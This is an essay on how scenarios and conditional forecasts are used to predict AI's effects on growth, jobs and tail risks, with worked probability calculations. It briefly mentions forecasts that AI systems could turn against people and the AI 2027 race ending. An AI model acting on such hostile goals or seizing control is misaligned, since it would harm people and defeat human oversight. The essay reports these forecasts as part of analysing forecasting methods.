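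Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing the future they recommend. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research, and each can verify that the other is complying. Companies publish how they train their models, other companies and countries catch up, and both sides agree to destroy the newest data centres if the deal collapses. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. Even on this slower path, the economy is roughly doubling every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37.

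According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. The case for the plan is based on conditional forecasts rather than this estimate. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if the world follows Plan A, but thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions. His argument rests mostly on the difference between these two forecasts, although they don't describe quite the same event.

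### Running one model under different settings

In the Anthropic Institute's paper, Korinek and colleagues built one model of the US economy and ran it three times. The model divides work into tasks, and separates workers in cognitive occupations, such as managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, from everyone else. AI takes over or speeds up some cognitive tasks, and workers who lose their jobs look for new ones, mostly in other occupations. The three cases start from the same estimates for mid-2026 but use different assumptions about 2030.

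| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
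| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The results differ so much mainly because the first three assumptions multiply. As an approximation:

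rise in productivity ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of tasks that AI affects, d is how often people use AI for those tasks, and a is the gain per use, as a natural logarithm. The substantial case gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The modest case gives 0.7% and the extreme case 14%. Each input is at most three times as large in the extreme case as in the modest one, but their product is twenty times as large. GDP rises more than productivity because automated work needs more machines. The extreme case has 56% more capital than an economy without AI.

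Labour's share of income depends on how often AI replaces workers. When AI replaces a worker on a task, all the wages for that task go to the owners of capital, even if the cost saving is small. In the extreme case, AI replaces the worker nine times out of ten, and no new human tasks make up for it. Workers as a whole then get 45% of an economy that is a third larger, which is almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital receive the entire gain. Unemployment depends on how easily people change occupation. The extreme case assumes that cognitive workers search for other kinds of work about a quarter as effectively as in normal times.

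Korinek and colleagues do not say which scenario is most likely, writing that "none of the three can be ruled out". Readers may still choose the middle one, the substantial case, partly because of a survey in the same paper. The economists asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. Only 3,259 people answered every question the model required, and their median result was GDP 8.6% higher in 2030 than without AI, close to the substantial case. The middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 19%. The survey measures what the public expects, and the economists do not offer it as their own forecast.

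Even if AI were certain to develop as in the extreme case, wages could rise or fall, depending on how easily the economy can add capital and how fast wages adjust. In the extreme case, the average wage is 9.7% higher than it would be without AI, but it is 9.2% lower if capital is hard to add and 30% higher if capital is unlimited. If wages adjust immediately, cognitive workers' wages end up 42% lower, with no extra unemployment. If wages adjust very slowly, cognitive workers' wages are 3% higher, but 24% of these workers are unemployed.

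Another problem is that, across the three cases, more capable AI always comes with more replacement of workers and fewer new tasks. In a footnote, the economists combine the capabilities of the substantial case with the job disruption of the extreme one, and assume that capital is scarce. GDP is then 7.2% higher, but workers' total income falls, and protecting the incomes of cognitive occupations would use up 84% of the gain in GDP. In the extreme case, the gain is almost three times what cognitive workers lose. A government could therefore find it harder to compensate these workers if AI is less capable but still replaces people, and a reader who looked only at the three main cases would miss this.

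Scenarios built from the same model share its omissions. Korinek and colleagues leave out financial crises, catastrophes, rapid progress in robotics, and the fall in spending when people lose their jobs. The last omission could make all three unemployment figures too low.

### What a scenario needs to serve as a condition

To forecast the unemployment rate in 2030 if the Slow Burn scenario happens, a forecaster has to know what would count as Slow Burn. The usual standards for scenarios don't help much with this. Abdelwahed and colleagues list them as requiring that a scenario be plausible, consistent, relevant to the organisation's decision and challenging to its expectations, and that the scenarios in a set differ in structure. A set can meet all of these standards without specifying where one scenario stops and the next begins.

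A condition must be defined clearly enough that people looking back from 2030 would agree on whether it came true. CFG's nine factors are good examples. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. A "multilateral agreement" means a binding agreement between at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China.

The finished stories are looser. In CFG's Plateau scenario, AI hits a hard ceiling and truly autonomous systems remain elusive. Yet in one of its two endings, an enormous training run succeeds and produces a system that works reliably over longer periods. Two forecasters who agree about everything that might happen in that world could still answer "what if Plateau?" differently, if only one of them counts it as a plateau.

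Conditions must also not overlap if their probabilities are to be added together. The Government Office for Science states that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will mix them or move from one to another. Overlap is harmless when a department is testing a policy. But if the world looks like Slow Burn until 2029 and then like Open Frontier, both scenarios have in a sense happened, and adding their probabilities counts that future twice. One remedy is to ask which scenario best describes the world on a particular date.

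Finally, the conditions together have to cover all the possibilities. The three economic cases are single points, and the real economy will almost certainly fall between or beyond them. Multiplying the first two rows of the table gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4%, 12% or 30%. Dividing the scale halfway between these values, at 8% and 21%, would give three ranges that cover every level of use without overlapping. Somebody would then have to measure the share, which is hard. In late 2025 about 18% of American firms used AI, but Korinek and colleagues set their 2026 figure for use on affected tasks at 10%, because firms that adopt AI apply it to few tasks and only some of the time. A narrative set such as the British one has no natural ranges, so it needs an extra category for "none of these". If forecasters put half their probability on that category, the set leaves out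 something important.

### Letting a story stand for a class of futures

A detailed story, however good, is too unlikely to serve as the condition for a forecast. If a story has twenty independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A forecast that depends on the whole story can therefore almost never be tested, and strictly it doesn't apply if only nineteen of the twenty details come true.

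In a well-made story, one event leads to another, so the details are not independent. If a story has twenty details, the first with an 80% chance and each later one with a 95% chance once those before it have happened, the whole story has about a 30% chance. *AI 2027* has far more than twenty details, and the complete story can't be more likely than the 10% or 20% that Lifland gave to its AIs' particular goals. The added detail may still make it feel more believable to readers.

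Forecasters can avoid this problem by treating the story as one member of a class of similar futures and conditioning on the whole class. In the example with twenty independent details, the chance that at least fifteen hold is about 80%. Counting details is a crude way to define the class, though, because some details, such as the leading company's name, hardly matter. A better way is to fix only the few features that would change the answer to the question and let everything else vary. For *AI 2027*, one such class might be all futures in which AI does virtually all the research at a leading AI company by the end of 2027.

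A forecast for a class of futures has to average over every future in it. The race ending is a disaster, but that does not make disaster likely in its class, which also contains the slowdown ending and many others that nobody has written. A story should show one fairly typical way the class could come about, or readers will plan for the wrong thing. In Open Frontier, AI progress slows because a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains, but progress could also slow, and open models catch up, without such a conflict.

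Polyscene, a program Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, applies this idea mechanically. An analyst supplies a starting situation, a list of events that could follow, what each actor wants, and the drivers, the features that distinguish one future from another. The program searches for chains of events up to a set length and keeps one story for each combination of drivers it can reach. Two stories that end with the same drivers count as the same scenario, even if the events leading there differ.

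One of the test cases, none of which involve AI, concerns a European manufacturer whose parts come from Asia through the Suez Canal. The drivers were whether the canal was closed, whether ships had diverted around it, and whether the manufacturer had stopped a production line. Starting from January 2021, Polyscene produced a scenario in which an accident blocks the canal, ships divert, and the authorities clear the blockage. Ships did divert from December 2023, but because of attacks on shipping, and container lines were still taking the longer route two years later. The scenario was therefore in the right class but had the wrong cause and duration. Preparing for a short blockage would have left the manufacturer poorly prepared for two years of delays, which suggests that the analyst should have made the length of the diversion a driver too.

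### Sets that vary only along familiar lines

Even scenarios that are very different from one another may differ only in ways their builders had already considered. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that a workshop usually has time for only three to five narratives, that these are often built from the two drivers that seem most uncertain, and that participants tend towards futures that feel familiar.

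The AI sets look vulnerable to this. The British, CFG and Anthropic Institute sets all depend heavily on how fast AI advances. When the Government Office for Science reviewed its 2023 uncertainties three years later, it made only small adjustments. It decided that they still captured the main uncertainties, despite what it calls profound changes in AI since then. That may well be correct, but one would also expect that conclusion from people who had spent three years thinking in those terms.

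The builders also did not work independently. CFG took ideas from a story about AI that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, sought feedback from people working on other scenarios, including *AI 2027*, and saw the first British set as confirmation that it had chosen the right method. Korinek and colleagues list *AI 2027* among the works to compare with their extreme case. If several sets include the same fast and dangerous future, that is weaker evidence that they have found the right possibilities than it would be if the teams had not read each other's work.

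Polyscene was partly meant to avoid such habits by searching every chain of events that the rules allow, without favouring likely ones. Its other test case was about which wars could break out among six countries after January 2021. Six countries make 15 pairs, and therefore 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of war and peace. With chains of up to five events, the program found eight of these combinations, involving wars between five of the pairs. Three of those five pairs did fight by January 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten did.

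That is a good result, but the team wrote the rules after the wars had happened and present the comparison as an illustration, not a test. They also counted any exchange of strikes as a war, including one between Iran and the United States that lasted about two days. When limited to five events, the program could not produce a future in which the war in Ukraine and a war between Iran and the United States happened at the same time, as they did in June 2025, because it needed seven events to do so.

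The program also can't find anything that the analyst left out of the list of events. During the drought at the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across the country by rail. Polyscene had no rail link in its model, so it routed the ships around South America. Abdelwahed and colleagues could use a standard classification of the things countries do to one another for wars, but they had none for shipping. They assembled 17 kinds of event from five sources and decided for themselves what each one required and caused. Anyone using the program for AI would probably have to do the same, and their list would reflect their own sense of what might happen.

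## How scenario probabilities connect conditional forecasts to the baseline

When a set of scenarios covers every possibility without overlaps, a forecaster can give each scenario a probability and combine the conditional forecasts into a baseline. One rule of probability theory gives the baseline's central figure, and another gives the uncertainty around it.

### The two rules

According to the law of total expectation, the unconditional mean is the average of the conditional means, with each one weighted by the probability of its scenario. For an outcome Y and scenarios s with probabilities pₛ:

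E[Y] = Σ pₛ × E[Y | s]

Here E stands for the mean, the vertical bar means "given", and Σ means adding up over all the scenarios.

The law of total variance does the same for uncertainty. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The total variance has two parts:

Var(Y) = Σ pₛ × Var(Y | s) + Σ pₛ × (E[Y | s] − E[Y])²

The first part is the average variance within the scenarios. The second is the between-scenario variance, which measures how far apart the scenarios' means are. If the forecaster learned which scenario would occur, the forecast's variance would fall by this second amount, on average.

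Karger and colleagues illustrate this with an invented forecaster who gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance. The forecaster expects growth of 8% if progress is rapid, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and 2% if it is not, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The baseline is the unconditional mean, 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2, or 4.4%. The variance within scenarios is 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.6², or 0.54, and the variance between them is 0.4 × 3.6² + 0.6 × 2.4², or 8.64. So 94% of the forecaster's total variance comes from uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The baseline is a correct average, but it is four standard deviations from the mean of either scenario, so the forecaster is almost certain that growth will not be close to it.

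### What the survey asked

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, Karger and colleagues asked the same people for a baseline, conditional forecasts and the probabilities that connect them, which is unusual. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI professionals (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts by the hour.

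Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group the researchers classed as well known. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American economists. This left the baseline unchanged but lowered the economists' growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%.

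The three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone has adopted it:

- **Slow:** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems in a new way. Robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days. Largely autonomous laboratories make rapid but incremental advances, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
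- **Rapid:** AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent. It can do years of research in days, weeks or months and can run a company as well as a very competent chief executive. Robots can do housework and fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

An AI system has to do these things as reliably as a professional, and for no more than the professional's salary, before they count.

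Respondents imagined a panel of experts looking back from the end of 2030 and choosing the scenario that best matched the world. They then gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. With this wording, the scenarios don't overlap or leave gaps. A world with AI far beyond the rapid scenario's description still counts as rapid, and one in which progress stops still counts as slow.

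On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. The question included preliminary results from an earlier survey, in which experts expected about 22% of such a panel to choose the rapid scenario, and this may have influenced the answers.

The table shows each group's median forecast for annual US growth, averaged over five years.

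| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth, 2025–2029** | | | | |
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| General public | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| **Growth, 2045–2049** | | | | |
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
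| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| General public | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The forecasts for "2030" cover the five years up to the beginning of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year. Even in the rapid scenario, the most capable systems might therefore arrive after that five-year period ends. The forecasts for "2050" are conditional on AI progress up to 2030, which leaves twenty years for AI to catch up after a slow start. Both features make the forecast growth rates differ less between scenarios than the effects of weak and powerful AI might.

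In their written explanations, the economists gave other reasons for expecting modest growth. According to Karger and colleagues, some pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected an ageing population, trade wars, or shortages of energy and chips to offset part of the gain.

### From the scenarios to the baseline

Applying the law of total expectation to the economists' forecasts for 2030 gives:

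0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47%

This is very close to the 2.5% they gave when asked directly. The same sum for 2050 gives 2.6%, and their direct answer was again 2.5%. Such a close match wasn't guaranteed, because the law applies to means and these are medians.

Now suppose the economists doubled the probability of the rapid scenario to 28% and scaled the other two down in proportion, to 32.3% and 39.7%. The sum becomes 2.60%, so the baseline rises by only about 0.14 points. The change is small because growth in the rapid scenario is only about one point higher than the average of the other two, and only 14% of the probability has moved. Even if the economists were certain of rapid progress, their baseline would be just 3.3%.

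A baseline of 2.5% is therefore weak evidence of what a forecaster thinks about AI. The economists arrive at it by giving rapid AI a 14% chance and expecting it to have a modest effect. Someone who gave rapid AI a 1% chance, but expected it to bring growth of nearly 16%, would arrive at the same mean while disagreeing with the economists about both the likelihood of rapid AI and its effect on growth.

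We can learn even less from a median than from a mean, because extreme values barely affect it. If the economists still gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance but expected 30% growth in it, a figure some writers on explosive growth have discussed, their mean would rise to 6.2% but their median would be only about 2.6%. The economists did not expect such a boom, but only their conditional forecasts show this.

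Two surveys come close to the doubling experiment. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, answered a shorter version of the main survey's questions between 9 February and 2 March 2026. Karger and colleagues report that the panel's 54 economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% among economists in the main survey. Both groups had a median growth forecast of 2.5% for 2030, but the panel's range was wider, with median 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.6% and 5.0%, compared with 1.0% and 4.0% in the main survey. Two groups can therefore differ by a factor of two on the chance of rapid AI and still report the same central forecast. The comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind, because the panel's economists were different people, recruited in a different way.

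### Answers that do not fit together

If a forecaster's probabilities cover all the scenarios, the baseline must lie between the lowest and highest conditional forecasts. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios can't coherently expect 5% overall. Karger and colleagues invited experts who had given such answers to revise them, then removed the answers that still broke the rule. For growth in 2030, this left 66 of the 69 economists. They did not invite members of the public to revise, and only 295 of the 401 remained. The baselines that ordinary people give can therefore contradict their own scenario forecasts.

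Incoherent ranges are harder to notice. Suppose an economist gives a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 1% to 4% for growth overall and 0% to 8% for growth in the rapid scenario, which the economist thinks has a 20% chance. These ranges are inconsistent if both distributions are bell curves, though each looks reasonable on its own. The overall variance is about 1.4, but the rapid scenario alone contributes 0.2 × 9.7, or about 1.9. The variance in the other scenarios would have to be negative, which is impossible. The economist either forgot about the rapid scenario when giving the overall range or exaggerated the uncertainty about growth in that scenario.

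Karger and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted a distribution to each person's percentiles. They report that between 11% and 21% of economists' distributions could not be made coherent, depending on the question and the year, although a table in their appendix gives a range of about 6% to 16%. For the public, the proportion reached 42% on one question. Some of these failures may come from the shape of the fitted curves rather than from incoherent beliefs.

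The variance calculations excluded the incoherent distributions, which may have affected the results. An answer is most likely to be incoherent when the respondent gives the rapid scenario a high probability and a wide range of outcomes, so the exclusion removed some of the people for whom that scenario matters most.

### How much of the uncertainty lies between the scenarios

The standard deviation of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 is 1.49 points overall, 1.36 points if the rapid scenario does not happen, and 1.98 points if it does. Ruling out the rapid scenario would therefore make their forecasts only 9% less uncertain, while learning that it was coming would make them 33% more uncertain. This is consistent with the law of total variance, which guarantees only that uncertainty falls on average.

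The total variance is 1.49², or about 2.23. Karger and colleagues find that about 95% of it lies within scenarios and only 5% between them. They also split each part into the uncertainty that individual economists expressed and the disagreement among them:

| Source of variance in growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
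| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The between-scenario share was at most 7% for everything they measured this way, including unemployment, household income and wealth inequality. This held for every group in both years.

Part of the explanation is that Karger and colleagues asked for percentiles only for the baseline and the rapid scenario, so they had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios into one. Any difference between slow and moderate progress therefore counts as variance *within* a scenario. Treating the three scenarios separately, with the economists' median forecasts as their means, raises the between-scenario share from about 5% to about 8.5%. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% so that a few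 extreme forecasts would not dominate the variance. The cap is reasonable if those forecasts are mistakes, but it also limits how much a small chance of explosive growth can add to the variance.

The main reason is the same under either choice, a gap of about one point between growth in the rapid scenario and growth in the others. Since the rapid scenario has a probability of 14%, the between-scenario variance is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or about 0.12. The gap would have to be more than four points for the scenarios to account for half of the total variance, and it was six for the invented forecaster at the start of this section.

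Scenarios that account for only a small share of the variance can still be useful for making decisions, because variance measures the spread of outcomes, not how much better a person could do by preparing for each of them.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

People who forecast the economic effects of AI can disagree about how capable it will become, or about what capable AI would do to the economy. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Tom Cunningham (2025), who works on the economics of AI, collected published forecasts, including two from 2023 that put the extra growth from AI at 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points a year. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", meaning that forecasters differ more over how capable AI will become than over how fast firms will adopt it or how well it can substitute for human work.

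The economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumes AI can profitably do a small share of tasks, expects it to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek have reviewed models in which AI can automate both production and research, and growth keeps accelerating. Because these results rest on different assumptions about what AI can do, they contradict each other less than they seem to.

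Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They attribute 16.1% of the variance in the 2030 forecasts to disagreement about growth within a scenario and only 0.3% to disagreement about which scenario will happen. Economists who read the same description of rapid AI progress still gave different growth forecasts, the middle half of which ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

Two simpler comparisons support them. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-average probability had a median baseline of 2.6% for 2030, compared with 2.2% for the rest, so beliefs about AI made only a small difference. Beliefs about economics made a much larger difference to forecasts of labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was about 62% in early 2026. For the rapid scenario, economists who expected growth of at least 5% forecast that participation would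 fall to 46.6% by 2050, while the others forecast 58%.

The figure of 0.3% is nevertheless less informative than it seems, because the small gap in growth between the scenarios limits how much disagreement about their probabilities can contribute. That contribution equals the variance of the economists' probabilities multiplied by the square of the gap, which is about one percentage point. Disagreement would be greatest if half the economists were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain that it would not happen. Even then, the contribution would be only 0.25 × 1², or about 0.25, which is less than the 0.36 or so contributed by disagreement about economics, meaning growth within a scenario.

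When the gap is large, the method can instead attribute most of the disagreement to AI. This happens in the full version of Karger and colleagues' invented example, which adds a second forecaster who gives rapid AI a 10% chance and expects it to bring growth of 6%. The survey's result therefore depends heavily on the view, shared by most of the economists, that even very capable AI would add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. If that view is wrong, the variance figures greatly understate how much the economists' disagreement about AI matters.

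Karger and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Each scenario bundles several abilities, such as research, writing and robotics. One economist might imagine a rapid scenario with highly capable software but clumsy robots, while another imagines both advancing together. Their growth forecasts would then differ because they were imagining different AI, but the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. The same happens if one economist imagines AI that barely qualifies as rapid and another imagines AI far beyond that threshold.

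They think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This suggests that respondents imagined a similar mix of abilities. It is weaker evidence that they imagined AI going equally far beyond the threshold, and differences in that could matter more for growth.

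*Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026) gives a reason to worry about this. After two years working on the economics of AI, Cunningham felt he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. Once he did, he concluded that it might happen and that "things would go bananas" if it did. The survey's rapid scenario is somewhat less extreme, but an economist could similarly accept it as an assumption without working through its implications. The survey also prominently displayed historical growth rates, and Karger and colleagues suggest respondents may have stayed too close to them.

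The two conclusions are about different people. The survey shows that economists disagree about the effects of a given level of AI, and few of them expect anything dramatic. Cunningham compared published forecasts, some of which assume more powerful AI than most of the survey's respondents may have had in mind. A typical economist and someone in the AI industry who expects superintelligence within a few years could well disagree mostly about how powerful AI will become. Testing that would require forecasts from both, conditional on superintelligence.

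### Updating the probabilities

The main survey collected answers from October 2025 to February 2026, and AI changed a good deal during that time. One question tested whether respondents knew the longest 50% time horizon that METR had measured. The correct answer, from August 2025, was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but by the time the survey closed, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. All the answers predate METR's October 2026 report on Anthropic.

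A reader who thinks the probabilities are out of date can replace them and keep the conditional forecasts. For example, raising the probability of the rapid scenario to 50% and scaling down the others gives a baseline of 2.8% for 2030. The baseline would change more if economists revised their view of what rapid AI would do. In the February panel, the median computer scientist forecast growth of 5.0% for 2030 in the rapid scenario, compared with 3.0% for the median economist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes another wave of the panel, in which forecasters thought that rapid progress could double growth in advanced economies.

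Growth would be a poor guide to which scenario is happening. If we treat the economists' forecasts as bell curves, growth of 3.3%, the figure they expect in the rapid scenario, is slightly more probable without rapid AI than with it. This is because their forecast for the rapid scenario covers such a wide range that no single figure near the middle is very likely. Updating the scenario probabilities requires events whose chances differ more between scenarios.

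Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, have attached forecast questions to a set of four scenarios. Questions like these can connect scenarios to events that people will observe much sooner. Suppose some event in 2027 has a 60% chance of happening if the world is heading for the rapid scenario, 20% for the moderate one and 5% for the slow one. With the economists' probabilities, its overall chance is:

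0.140 × 0.60 + 0.474 × 0.20 + 0.386 × 0.05 = 19.8%

The rapid scenario accounts for 8.4 of those 19.8 points. If the event happens, the probability of the rapid scenario should rise from 14% to 8.4/19.8, or about 42%. If it does not happen, the probability should fall to about 7%.

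## Why uncertainty about rare outcomes differs from uncertainty around the baseline

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance, and their pooled 10th-to-90th percentile range for growth around 2030 was 0.73% to 4.56%. Forecasters can compare that range with decades of growth figures and with the errors of earlier growth forecasts. But no economy has yet had AI that outperforms people at most work, so both the 14% and any estimate of what would follow rest on judgement.

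### What the two kinds rest on

Forecasters estimate the range around a baseline from many past forecast errors, or from the parameters of a model they trust, so more data improves the estimate. As a rule of thumb, collecting four times as many errors halves the uncertainty about their typical size.

Epidemic forecasters had an unusually large record of this kind. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected more than 70 million predictions in its first 18 months and combined the submitted models into one forecast each week. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who include leaders of the Hub, checked how often the combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the true number. One week ahead, the ranges contained it between 89% and 92% of the time. For forecasts of cases three and four weeks ahead, the figure fell below 80%.

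These misses came in clusters, so the Hub could not have corrected for them just by widening its ranges a little. During some runs of weeks, the 95% ranges for cases and hospitalisations contained fewer than half of the true numbers, and the forecasts missed rapid rises and falls. The longer-range forecasts could look accurate for months and then do badly for weeks. In September 2021 the Hub stopped publishing case forecasts more than one week ahead. Reich and colleagues considered adjusting the ranges to reflect past errors, but worried that this might make them too wide to be useful. The 70 million predictions covered only a few waves of the pandemic, so they provided plenty of evidence about ordinary weeks but very little about turning points.

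The probability of a tail event depends on similar turning points. Forecasters have few or no past cases from which to estimate it, and their estimate also depends on whether the model that described ordinary times still holds.

### One range with two different tails

Two forecasters can agree on a range and still disagree greatly about outcomes outside it. Suppose one of them fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the economists' range. The middle of the range is 2.645%, and each end is 1.915 percentage points away. That distance equals 1.282 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 1.49 points. Growth of 10% is then 4.9 standard deviations above the middle.

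The other forecaster fits a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is also a symmetrical hump but has much heavier tails. Its 90th percentile is 1.638 units above the middle, so one unit is 1.17 percentage points, and growth of 10% is 6.3 units above the middle.

| | Normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 10th to 90th percentile | 0.73% to 4.56% | 0.73% to 4.56% |
| Middle half of the distribution | 1.6% to 3.7% | 1.8% to 3.5% |
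| Chance of growth above 10% | about 4 in 10 million | about 0.4%, or 1 in 250 |
| Chance of growth above 15% | less than 1 in 10 quadrillion | about 1 in 1,100 |

The two curves give probabilities of growth above 10% that differ by a factor of about ten thousand. The economists' 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles can't show which curve is closer to what they believe. Karger and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each person's growth forecasts before pooling them, which is convenient for estimating variance but a poor way to learn what anyone thinks about extreme growth. The superforecasters gave median forecasts close to the economists', but they put more probability on growth above 10% in the rapid scenario.

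Past growth figures are little help in estimating the chance of a rare boom. The forecasts are for five-year averages, and the United States has had about 16 five-year periods since the Second World War, none with average growth near 10%. The chance of seeing no such boom in 16 periods is 94% if the Student t curve is right and almost 100% if the normal curve is right, so its absence barely favours either curve. With 95% confidence, it rules out only probabilities above about 17% per period. Ruling out everything above 0.4% at the same confidence level would take about 750 periods without a boom, or more than 3,700 years of an unchanging economy. Sixteen periods are enough, though, for a fair estimate of average growth, with a standard error only a quarter as large as the spread between individual periods.

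American growth averaged more than 10% a year from 1940 to 1944, when the country mobilised for war. A forecaster has to judge whether those years belong in the sample, since this can't be calculated. Including them raises the observed frequency of such growth from zero to about 6%.

### Three parts of tail uncertainty

Uncertainty about a rare outcome has three parts: whether the conditions that could produce it will arise, what will follow if they do, and whether anyone has thought of those conditions.

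In the growth survey, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and their pooled range for 2030 growth in that scenario was 1.21% to 6.42%. A normal distribution fitted to that range puts the chance of growth above 10% at 0.12%. Multiplying this by the scenario's 14% chance gives about 0.016%, or 1 in 6,000. That is nearly 400 times the figure from a single normal curve, even though both use the same economists' answers and the same thin-tailed shape. Most of the difference comes from treating rapid AI progress as a separate scenario with its own wider range.

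Evidence about one part of the estimate may not help much with another. In the invented example of an event in 2027, an early sign raises the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 42%, which would triple the chance of growth above 10% to about 0.05%. The chance of such growth given rapid progress would stay at 0.12%, because better information about AI's abilities does not show how an economy would absorb them. Earlier technologies such as electricity are some guide to that, but only if AI resembles them.

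The chance that everyone has missed something is the hardest to estimate. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme expectations of AI progress. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 2% probability to a development that nobody in the survey described, and a one-in-ten chance that such a development would push growth above 10%. That adds 0.2 percentage points to the probability of growth above 10%, twelve times as much as the described scenario contributes. Both inputs are guesses, so the final probability depends mostly on the part with the least evidence.

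### Extreme value theory and its need for a stable process

Statisticians do have a method for estimating the chance of events larger than any on record. Extreme value theory uses only the largest observations, because the ordinary ones say little about the shape of the tail. The statistician picks a high threshold u, keeps the observations above it, and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses follow approximately the same formula once the threshold is high enough:

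P(X > u + y given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is positive, the distribution is "heavy-tailed" or "fat-tailed", and the chance of exceeding a large value x shrinks roughly in proportion to x^(−α), where α = 1/ξ is the tail exponent. Doubling x therefore divides that chance by about 2^α, which is 8 when α is 3, as in the Student t example, and 2 when α is 1.

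If the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. The mean adds up each size multiplied by its probability, and when doubling the size no more than halves the probability, each successive doubling adds at least as much to the mean as the one before. Real disasters have a maximum size, since an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, but the average of past cases can still be nearly useless for predicting the next one.

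Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) point out in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that engineers use extreme value theory to estimate extreme sea levels, including ones higher than any on record, and that the Netherlands builds its dykes to withstand them. In densely populated areas, the standard is to withstand a flood expected once in 10,000 years, a period far longer than tide records cover.

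Extrapolating from past extremes works only if the next one comes from the same process. When sea level rises, old flood records become misleading, and the statistician has to model the change separately. Yaneer Bar-Yam argues that growing global travel has similarly made pandemics more likely, so the intervals between historical outbreaks understate current risk.

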